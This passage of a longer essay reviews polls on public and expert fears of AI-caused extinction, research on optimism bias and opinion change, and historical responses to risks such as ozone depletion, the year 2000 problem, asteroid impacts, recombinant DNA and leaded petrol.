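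AI experts are more optimistic than the public about AI's overall effects. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) found that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Elon University's *Poll* (2025) found that the public was also considerably more negative than experts about what AI would do to people's curiosity, creativity and decision-making, and more likely to answer "don't know". The AI Impacts surveys showed that experts can be optimistic about AI's overall effects and still give a high estimate of extinction risk.

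Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, dismissed the Politico results as a typical "techno-panic". He argued that most people have heard frightening stories about AI but have not yet felt its benefits, and noted that in every country except Spain at least a third of respondents rarely or never used it. If he were right, people who use AI more should worry about it less. Young Americans report using AI more than older ones (CBS News, 2026), yet in an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of people under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Age groups differ in many other ways, but experience with AI does not reassure everyone.

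The findings may not apply outside the West, or equally across Western countries. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of mostly American and British surveys, warns against generalising from them. In a survey of nine countries, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. More than 40% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or did not know, according to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*.

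### Why the figures vary so much

The share of Americans who appear to fear extinction from AI ranges from 16% to 73%, depending on the question. Two of the lower figures come from YouGov (2025) and YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Poll of Americans | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
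| Politico, September 2026 | at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction (choose up to three) | 16% |

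The two YouGov polls are the most comparable because they took place less than two months apart and each surveyed about 1,100 people from the same online panel. When YouGov asked about AI alone, 43% were concerned. When it asked people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, 16% picked AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change and 26% for a pandemic. Many people evidently worry about AI when asked about it but don't consider it one of the main threats.

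The ranking does not show how likely people think each outcome is. Someone who considers AI very dangerous but ranks it fourth counts the same as someone who has never worried about it. A person who thinks humanity will never die out can still tick three boxes.

Pollsters have also tested whether a leading question produced the concern. An earlier YouGov poll had asked about AI on its own, so in April 2023 YouGov listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and dropped the opening questions that might have alarmed people. The results were almost identical. In the reworded poll, 46% were concerned about AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023). The worry therefore persists when a poll mentions other dangers, but disappears when people have to choose between them. Another YouGov survey asked whether "a technology"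 would end the human race, without naming AI, and found 41% concerned and 45% not.

These answers can't be converted into probabilities. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may reasonably be very concerned. "Moderate risk" is also vague. An AI researcher who gives the median answer of 10% might call that risk moderate, or significant because everyone would die. People who have no idea how likely extinction is may also choose "moderate" because it is near the middle of the scale.

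The Politico poll shows a majority only when people who saw a moderate risk are counted. In the United States, 17% thought destruction almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Without the moderate group, the total is 37%, close to the 33% in the ABC News poll who saw a high risk. In both polls, then, about a third of Americans saw a serious risk of extinction.

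Most of these questions also set no deadline. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 500 years can give the same answer as Hubinger, who was talking about the next ten. Rethink Priorities (2023) avoided this problem by asking separately about 10 and 50 years. Respondents may also be thinking of people misusing AI rather than a system that turns against its makers. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

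People who say they fear AI do not necessarily give high forecasts when polls ask for numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public put the chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050 lower than either experts or superforecasters did.

### Trust in those who would have to respond

None of these polls measured how likely people think an adequate response is. Some included related questions, and respondents were not confident. In May 2026, two-thirds of Americans told CBS News that government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use of AI. Most Democrats and independents agreed, while Republicans were divided. But "appropriate use" covers much more than preventing a catastrophe, and people who doubted the government were especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

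Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Its questions came closer to separating the technology from the response. Half of respondents thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if it came without proper safeguards. This is a conditional estimate, like b in the earlier formula, but for a much milder outcome. In a separate question, half expected developers to build "expert-level" AI, able to match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, with minimal safeguards, which is roughly a forecast that the response will be inadequate. The published results do not show whether the same people gave both answers, so the two figures can't be multiplied to give an overall risk.

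People trust AI companies least. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, and only 3% had a lot. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. People trust governments somewhat more, but not by much in the United States. Pew found that 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. So did 53% of AI experts, so their greater optimism about AI does not seem to come from faith in regulators.

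Elsewhere, people trust their governments more. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own government to regulate AI, compared with 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Of these, the two countries that matter most for controlling advanced AI were the least trusted. Pew did its interviews in early 2025, before the events of 2026.

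Distrust of this kind is only weak evidence about what governments will do. In October 2025, just 22% of Americans had a favourable opinion of Congress, according to Yahoo/YouGov. Many would therefore probably doubt its ability to handle any problem, but an unpopular legislature can still pass a law on AI.

Public demand could make such a law more likely. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% said the reverse. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI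 under human control.

But the same poll found that few Americans think either main party is better at handling AI. A voter who wants stricter rules may therefore not know whom to vote for, and politicians have less to gain from the issue than one would expect from the 86% figure.

### Whether people are naturally too optimistic

Psychologists have a well-known reason to expect complacency. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, Neil Weinstein (1980) asked 258 American college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events, such as owning a home, and less likely to experience bad ones, such as a heart attack. They can't all have been right, because the students' average chances can't be better than the class average.

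Later research tried to explain why such optimism persists when people learn the facts. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked people to estimate their chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, told them the average risk for people like them, and then asked again. Participants changed their estimates more when the average risk was lower than they had estimated than when it was higher. If people responded to information about AI risk in the same way, good news would reassure them more than bad news would alarm them.

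Both findings may partly be statistical artifacts. Harris and Hahn (2011) showed that a group can look optimistic even if nobody in it is. Suppose that 5 of 100 students will get an illness, that every student knows who will get it, and that all rate their own risk on a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 95 healthy students answer −3 and the other 5 answer +3. The average is −2.7, which looks like extreme optimism, although every answer is right. Real students know much less about their future, but for rare misfortunes, any partial knowledge, such as a healthy family history, also lowers the average.

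Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues (2016) made a related objection to the updating experiments in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*. A woman might put her own risk of a disease at 40% because it runs in her family, and believe that the average is 10%. If she then learns that the average is 30%, the experiment classes this as good news because 30% is below 40%, but to her it is bad news because the disease is more common than she thought. In the team's simulations, perfectly rational agents also appeared to favour good news, and five experiments with better controls gave no evidence of a bias. Sharot's group replied that the effect survived further tests, and the dispute continues.

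Even if the bias is real, it concerns how people judge their own risks, usually compared with other people's. Human extinction allows no such comparison, because everyone would share the same fate. The bias could matter more inside AI companies, where each developer can easily believe that its own systems are safer than its rivals'. Coxon's description of the race at Anthropic fits that pattern but is not a test of the bias.

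People are often pessimistic about society as a whole. *Temporal pessimism and spatial optimism in environmental assessments* (Gifford and colleagues, 2009) surveyed people in 18 countries, who generally expected the environment to get worse but thought their own area was in better shape than the rest of the world. Americans show a similar gap over AI. In the ABC News poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 54% were confident that they could tell AI-made content from human work, but only 21% were confident that other people could. Because the response to AI depends mostly on other people, those who are confident in themselves may still have little confidence in that response.

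The best evidence about trust in others to act comes from research on climate change. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre et al., 2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. It found that 69% said they would give 1% of their income each month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43% of their fellow citizens would. This resembles Schubert's sleepwalk bias. The survey may exaggerate the error, though, because respondents could say yes without paying, and 43% could be closer to the share who would really pay.

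This research gives little reason to assume that people overestimate humanity's response to AI. None of the studies asked about that response, and those on collective problems suggest, if anything, that people underestimate humanity's response to such problems.

### How argument and news change people's estimates

The March 2026 public event at Harvard also provided rare data on how opinions changed. Nate Soares talked about his and Yudkowsky's book for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

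The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 61%, did not change their answer. The change came mainly from newcomers.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

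Newcomers and experienced listeners gave similar estimates before the event and differed only afterwards, which suggests that people who had rarely heard the arguments did not hold their first opinion firmly. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. This is slightly worrying whichever side is right, because an hour of one side's best case, even with objections, does not justify much certainty. The figures for experts mean little, because only two people changed their minds.

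The study can't show how the public at large would react, because its audience was self-selected. It also had no comparison group that heard something else, and it didn't check whether the changes lasted. Respondents may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, so any who left early because the talk failed to convince them are missing from the results. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study.

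Because the question assumed "unimpeded" development, a listener who was certain that governments would step in could have answered 90% without being worried. The survey therefore could not show whether people became more or less confident that someone would restrict AI.

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence that news affects how much people worry about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments in which a total of 10,800 people saw randomly assigned headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more overall. A month of alarming coverage, like that of September 2026, is therefore likely to raise fear of extinction somewhat, but perhaps not above people's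 other concerns about AI.

### The optimism that remains

Many people who fear advanced AI think it is a long way off. Bryson Gillette's respondents expected "superhuman" AI, the survey's term for superintelligence, to take much longer than expert-level AI. They had read in the survey that many researchers think the step between them could take months or even weeks, but few accepted this. They may be right to doubt it, but Todd found that the public has underestimated AI progress before, so any comfort people take from expecting slow progress may be misplaced.

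While 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, 23% thought technical obstacles or governments would prevent it from ever being developed. The share expecting prevention was 15% among people who scored well on a test about what AI can already do and 31% among those who scored badly, but it was 36% among people who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert. Confidence in one's knowledge of AI seems to have the opposite effect from actual knowledge, although the self-described experts were probably younger and more likely to work in technology, which could also explain their answers.

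A more common attitude is to be worried and carry on as usual. SmarterArticles notes that the largest AI safety protest up to February 2026, held in London, drew only about 300 people, and that a March 2026 Gallup survey of Americans' worries did not include AI among its 16 topics. The protest is fair evidence of low commitment at the time, though it took place half a year before the September warnings. The Gallup survey is poor evidence because respondents could not choose a topic that Gallup had left out. Public First did offer AI development as an option when it polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in June 2026. Just over a third placed it among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). Many of them were probably thinking of jobs rather than extinction.

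People's beliefs about climate change do not always determine how they vote. A participant in the online discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* recalled a survey in which over half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, and noted that green parties in Europe had not surged as a result. People may vote on other issues because those seem more urgent, or because no party seems likely to solve climate change.

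The belief that someone will deal with AI risk is the hardest attitude to detect. Most Americans say they distrust the institutions that pollsters name, so few can be relying on Congress or the heads of AI companies. They may still assume that experts or officials in general will step in before things go badly wrong, and if enough people assume this, it adds to the complacency problem. Polls rarely ask people who see little risk whether they are counting on such help. People's behaviour doesn't reveal this belief either, because those who feel powerless may leave the problem to others just as optimists do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he had no way to control where AI was going.

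## Past risks that were met in time

People who expect humanity to deal with AI often point to dangers it has already dealt with. Four well-known ones are the thinning of the ozone layer, the year 2000 computer problem, asteroid impacts and early genetic engineering. These cases show what a timely response involves and how much credit the people who responded deserve. None has ended in disaster, but that is partly why they are famous, so they can't show how often societies succeed.

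Six questions make such cases easier to compare:

- How long was the lead time, meaning the years between the first credible warning and the first binding action?
- Did visible harm come before action?
- What did action cost, and who paid?
- Was a substitute at hand for whatever people had to give up?
- Could rivals gain by carrying on while others stopped?
- Would things have gone badly without action?

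When a society solves a problem that was cheap to fix and that no one opposed fixing, this does not show that it could solve an expensive one, and it shows little if the danger was never large.

| | Ozone depletion | Year 2000 problem | Asteroid impacts | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 4 years to a US ban, 13 to a treaty | about 5 years | 25 years to a law | about 3 years |
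| Visible harm first? | not before the first bans, but before the treaty | only minor errors | no | no |
| Cost and payer | about $21 billion for the US, mainly producers and their customers | hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly the owners of computers | a few million dollars a year at first, US taxpayers | delayed research, mainly scientists |
| Substitute | yes for spray cans, later for other uses | yes, known repairs | none needed | safer laboratories and weakened bacteria |
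| Could rivals gain? | yes, until the treaty restricted trade | hardly | no | yes |
| Bad outcome without action? | almost certainly | disputed | very unlikely so far | probably not |

### Ozone depletion

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers liked CFCs for spray cans and refrigerators because the chemicals react with almost nothing. For the same reason, CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can repeat the cycle until it has destroyed many thousands of ozone molecules.

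Before anyone had measured any ozone loss caused by CFCs, many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 US regulators banned CFCs from nearly all of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway also acted early. Removing CFCs from spray cans was fairly easy because companies could switch to other propellants that often cost less.

Restricting CFCs in refrigerators, foams and solvents was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, and other manufacturers argued that the theory was unproven, and European governments with producers of their own resisted strict limits. The threat also came to seem smaller, as the estimate of eventual ozone loss in reports for the US National Academy of Sciences fell from 16.5% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when it no longer expected strict rules.

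In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Governments had adopted the Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer two months earlier, but concrete obligations came only with the Montreal Protocol, as Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026) notes. Governments adopted the protocol on 16 September 1987, with rich countries agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists were still flying research aircraft through the hole to find its cause. Once they had shown that chlorine was responsible, governments strengthened the treaty, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996.

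A country outside the Montreal Protocol could have taken over the CFC market, so the negotiators barred members from trading the chemicals with non-members. The treaty also served the United States' own interests. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the same estimates, discussed in Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the United States would have gained more than $1.3 trillion even if it had acted alone.

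The treaty gave poorer countries extra time and money. Its fund had a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). That is about $320 million a year, which is very little for a worldwide industrial change.

#### The state of the recovery

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. According to their 2022 assessment, if policies stay in place, the layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats those dates. The next full report is due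 at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

The ozone layer may take longer to recover than the 2022 assessment expected. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, or feedstocks, for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that negotiators allowed this because they assumed only about 0.5% would escape into the air. More than that escapes. These emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

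A response that began well can need maintenance for decades after the public has stopped thinking about it. Part of that work is checking what factories emit, which governments have trouble doing. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell, so monitoring worked in that case. But at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, although measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, still exceed what countries report. They set the fund for 2027–2029 at $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated the need at $1.23 billion or more. The leftover money suggests that some projects lacked more than funding, but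 the fund is still far below that estimate.

#### How much luck was involved

The danger to the ozone layer was almost certainly real. In 2009, Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, and his colleagues simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol. In their simulation, CFC production grew by 3% a year, and about two-thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065.

Governments may not deserve all the credit. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and some of them stood to profit from selling the replacements. DuPont resisted a ban for years but supported international limits in 1986, when it had good prospects of leading the market for substitutes. Luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry could have developed similar compounds with bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than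 chlorine. A severe hole might then have opened over the whole world in the 1970s, before anyone understood why. The thirteen years it took to reach a treaty were short enough partly because industry had used chlorine instead.

### The year 2000 problem

Programmers used to save computer memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. In 2000, a program that calculated ages by subtracting years would subtract 65 from 00 and give the age of someone born in 1965 as minus 65. Banks, power companies and hospitals all relied on software that stored years this way.

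The computer scientist Bob Bemer had warned about the year 2000 computer problem by 1971, when the deadline was nearly thirty years away and few managers cared. The industry began to take notice after Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, published *Doomsday 2000* in the magazine *Computerworld* in 1993. In February 1998 President Bill Clinton ordered US agencies to ensure that no critical federal programme would fail. The lead time between warning and order is about 5 years counting from de Jager's article, but would be 27 counting from Bemer's warning.

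Repairs were slow but straightforward. Programmers searched the code for dates and either stored the year with four digits or changed the program to read low numbers, such as 00 to 30, as 2000 to 2030. They then set test machines to the new date to see what broke. The consulting firm Gartner forecast that the work would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. In November 1999 the US Department of Commerce estimated American spending at about $100 billion, or about $365 per resident.

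Very little broke on 1 January, and the failures were isolated, though serious for the people affected. The Pentagon could not process images from some of its spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome test results. Staff did not find the mistake until May.

#### Countries that spent little

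Italy, Russia and South Korea started preparing for Y2K late and spent much less than the United States or Britain, and they also had few problems. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending was therefore wasteful. He thought many organisations could have waited and fixed whatever failed. Many small businesses in rich countries had done nothing, and most of those had no serious trouble. They are better evidence for his view than Russia is, because they worked in the same economies as the firms that spent heavily.

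Defenders of the repair work reply that late starters were not a fair comparison. The late starters often used fewer computers and had more manual backups. They also benefited from other people's spending, because a software company that had written a repair for its American customers could send it to an Italian one at almost no extra cost. In his 2017 lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the problem, listed serious faults that teams found and corrected in time.

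Each side is probably right about different spending. A small shop with a new personal computer could wait and see, but a bank with forty-year-old payment programs could not, since it might have had hundreds of failures at once and no working records to correct them from. The results in low-spending countries show that the last billions bought little, but not that the first billions were also unnecessary.

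Even if the repairs prevented a great deal of damage, the year 2000 problem was unusually suited to an orderly response. Everyone knew the exact deadline, and companies had good reason to meet it, because repairs protected their own business and skipping them gained little and risked a lot. AI has no such deadline, and its developers may gain by hurrying. The response to the year 2000 problem is therefore good evidence that large organisations can finish tedious, expensive work on time, but not that they will restrain each other in a race.

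### Asteroid impacts

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had wiped out the dinosaurs. Objects that size hit Earth perhaps once in a hundred million years. An asteroid one kilometre wide hits roughly every 500,000 years and could kill a large part of humanity by filling the air with dust and ruining harvests.

Astronomers proposed a systematic search for near-Earth objects in 1992, and in July 1994 people watched through telescopes as pieces of a comet struck Jupiter and left marks as large as the Earth. That same month a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA to plan a survey. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached this goal only slightly late. In 2011 Amy Mainzer and her colleagues used a space telescope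 to estimate that there were about 980 such asteroids, of which astronomers had found 93%. They have now found more than 95%, and none of the known ones is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

The survey lowered the estimated risk without changing any asteroid's path. Kilometre-sized asteroids hit Earth once every 500,000 years on average, which gives a 0.02% chance of an impact in any given century. With 95% of these asteroids found and ruled out, only the remaining 5% count towards the risk, so the estimate falls to about 0.001%. Humanity would almost certainly have been just as safe over those thirty years if nobody had looked, but people would not have known it.

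The search was also cheap. NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that the programme's annual budget had been $4 million in 2009 and had since grown to $40 million. Nobody had to give up a product, and no industry or rival country profits from undiscovered asteroids. The programme did worse when the task became harder. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres wide, enough to destroy a city or a small country, by the end of 2020. NASA missed that deadline and has still found fewer than half. The technical means existed, but for years neither Congress nor the White House provided enough money for the space telescope that would have done most of the searching.

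Finding an asteroid on course to hit Earth is useful only if people can deflect it or evacuate the area it would hit. On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Before the impact, each orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes. NASA needed to change that time by at least 73 seconds for the mission to succeed. The impact changed it by 33 minutes, because the rock thrown off by the crash gave the asteroid an extra push. The mission cost about $325 million.

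The Dimorphos impact tested a response before anyone needed it, which is rare in the history of large risks. It does not prove that the method would work on every asteroid. An asteroid a kilometre wide would have about 240 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same blow would barely move it, and engineers would need decades of warning or a much stronger push. In 1994 Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Nature* that the ability to steer asteroids away from the Earth could also be used to steer them towards it.

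### Recombinant DNA

Genetic engineering is the closest of these cases to AI in that the people doing the work were the ones who raised the alarm. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put off the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found an easy way to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.

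Berg led the committee that the academy set up. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The request had no legal force, but almost all researchers seem to have respected it.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed only an ordinary laboratory, and the most dangerous permitted work needed sealed rooms. They advised against some experiments altogether, and wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned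 these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and made compliance a condition of its funding. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines, though most did. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further, halting some of the work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months and then passing its own law.

The rules on recombinant DNA put some scientists at a disadvantage in the race to make human insulin. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to take its attempt to a high-security military laboratory at Porton Down in England. A rival group working with the new company Genentech built the insulin genes from chemicals instead of copying them from human cells. The strictest rules did not cover this method, and Genentech won. A rule can push competitors towards methods it doesn't cover, though in this case the method was probably harmless.

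#### Whether the fears were justified

An NIH team tested these fears by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to the result. It reported in 1979 that most versions infected no mice, and the few that did were much less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH had already begun to relax its guidelines, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special precautions. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. Berg still defended the pause, but he wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists had since done countless experiments without a reported incident.

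The historian Susan Wright disputes part of this account. In *Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?* (1986), she argued that the experts who declared the work safe had mostly considered whether one weakened laboratory strain could cause an epidemic. They had paid less attention to other organisms and to laboratory workers, while scientists and companies were pressing for looser rules. Decades without a known disaster suggest that serious danger from ordinary experiments is unlikely, but the NIH did not have that evidence when it relaxed the rules.

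If the hazard was small, the pause shows that scientists can agree to stop, but not that stopping prevented any harm. The pause covered only certain experiments and lasted less than a year, at a time when few groups could do them and the industry that would profit from them barely existed. Participants at Asilomar deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then setting up Biopreparat, which pursued such weapons, including genetically engineered ones, behind a civilian front. Western scientists did not learn of its scale until the end of the Cold War. A voluntary pause among people who publish their work can't restrain a secret programme, and that weakness could matter much more in AI.

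### Why prevention looks like a false alarm

When a response prevents a disaster, the result looks the same as if there had never been any danger. The lack of major computer failures on 1 January 2000 could mean that the work to fix the Year 2000 bug succeeded or that the bug was never a serious danger. People choose between these explanations mostly based on what they already thought of that work.

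Two people can reason correctly from the same event and still disagree about whether a danger was serious, if they disagree about whether the action against it worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is serious, and that a serious danger will certainly end in disaster unless people act. They act, and no disaster follows. If she believes the action had a 90% chance of working, she would have given a 45% chance to the danger being serious and the action averting it, and a 50% chance to the danger not being serious. She should now put the chance that it was serious at 45/95, or about 47%, hardly lower than before. Her neighbour thinks the action was useless, so he concludes that the danger was never serious, because a serious one would have ended in disaster.

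The absence of a disaster doesn't show whether precautions prevented it or it would never have happened, so researchers need other evidence. For ozone, they can measure chlorine in the air and calculate what more of it would have done to the ozone layer. For the year 2000 problem, they can look at the faults programmers found or at how organisations that made no repairs fared. For recombinant DNA, the NIH carried out the feared experiment on mice under strict containment. Astronomers can calculate the path of each asteroid they find, so they know the ones found so far would have missed Earth anyway.

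The ozone hole's size in a single year can give a false impression of whether the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to NASA (2025), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica that kept the air cold. Newman estimated that it could have been 1–2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine levels had been as high as in 2000 (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

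Politicians get little reward for preventing disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US election results with disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation, although a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Incentives can favor preparation when a danger has a well-known deadline. Quiggin noted that managers before 2000 risked more blame for a failure than for wasting money on repairs. AI has no such deadline, so politicians may find it easier to delay preparing for its risks.

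AI safety measures will be hard to judge for the same reason. If a company withholds a model it considers dangerous and no attack follows, critics can say the model was harmless and the company wanted publicity. Outsiders could check by testing the withheld model in isolation, much as the NIH tested its bacteria. They would learn whether the model could have done the harm its makers feared, though not whether anyone would have used it that way.

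## Past risks that were met late or only in part

Experts warned early about leaded petrol, nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics, but each response came late or dealt with only part of the danger. The table applies the six questions from the previous section to all four. Like the successes, these are famous cases, so they can't show how often societies fail.

| | Leaded petrol | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | Pandemics before 2020 |
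|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | about 50 years to lasting US limits | 24 years to a test ban, 33 to limits on arsenals | 32 years to the Kyoto Protocol | 2 years from SARS to binding rules, which most countries did not fully carry out |
| Visible harm first? | yes, deaths of workers | yes, Hiroshima and Nagasaki | some | yes, earlier epidemics |
| Cost and payer | small, mainly refiners and drivers | lost military advantage, governments | very large, producers and users of energy | billions of dollars a year, taxpayers |
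| Substitute | yes, from the start | no | few at first, many now | none needed |
| Could rivals gain? | only companies | yes, greatly | yes | hardly |
| Bad outcome without action? | it happened | unknown | it is happening | it happened |

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to fuel stops engine knock, the uneven burning that wastes power and damages engines. Doctors had long known that lead is poisonous. In 1922, before leaded fuel went on sale, a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned that its exhaust would leave lead dust along busy roads.

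The additive soon harmed the people who made it. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, some after violent hallucinations, and dozens more fell ill. New York City and several other places banned the fuel, and its makers suspended sales in 1925. A government committee then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over a few months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that harm might take longer to appear and asked the government to fund further research. The government did not, and sales resumed in 1926.

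For the next four decades, Robert Kehoe produced most of the research. He was medical adviser to the company that sold the additive and ran an industry-funded laboratory. He argued that everyone naturally carries some lead and that it does no harm below a certain level. One of his comparison groups was a remote Mexican village without cars, where people also had lead in their bodies, but they ate from lead-glazed dishes.

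The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged Kehoe's view in 1965. He had needed to remove lead contamination from his laboratory to measure the age of the Earth, and had realised how widespread it was. He calculated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as people naturally would. The Public Health Service did not renew his research contract.

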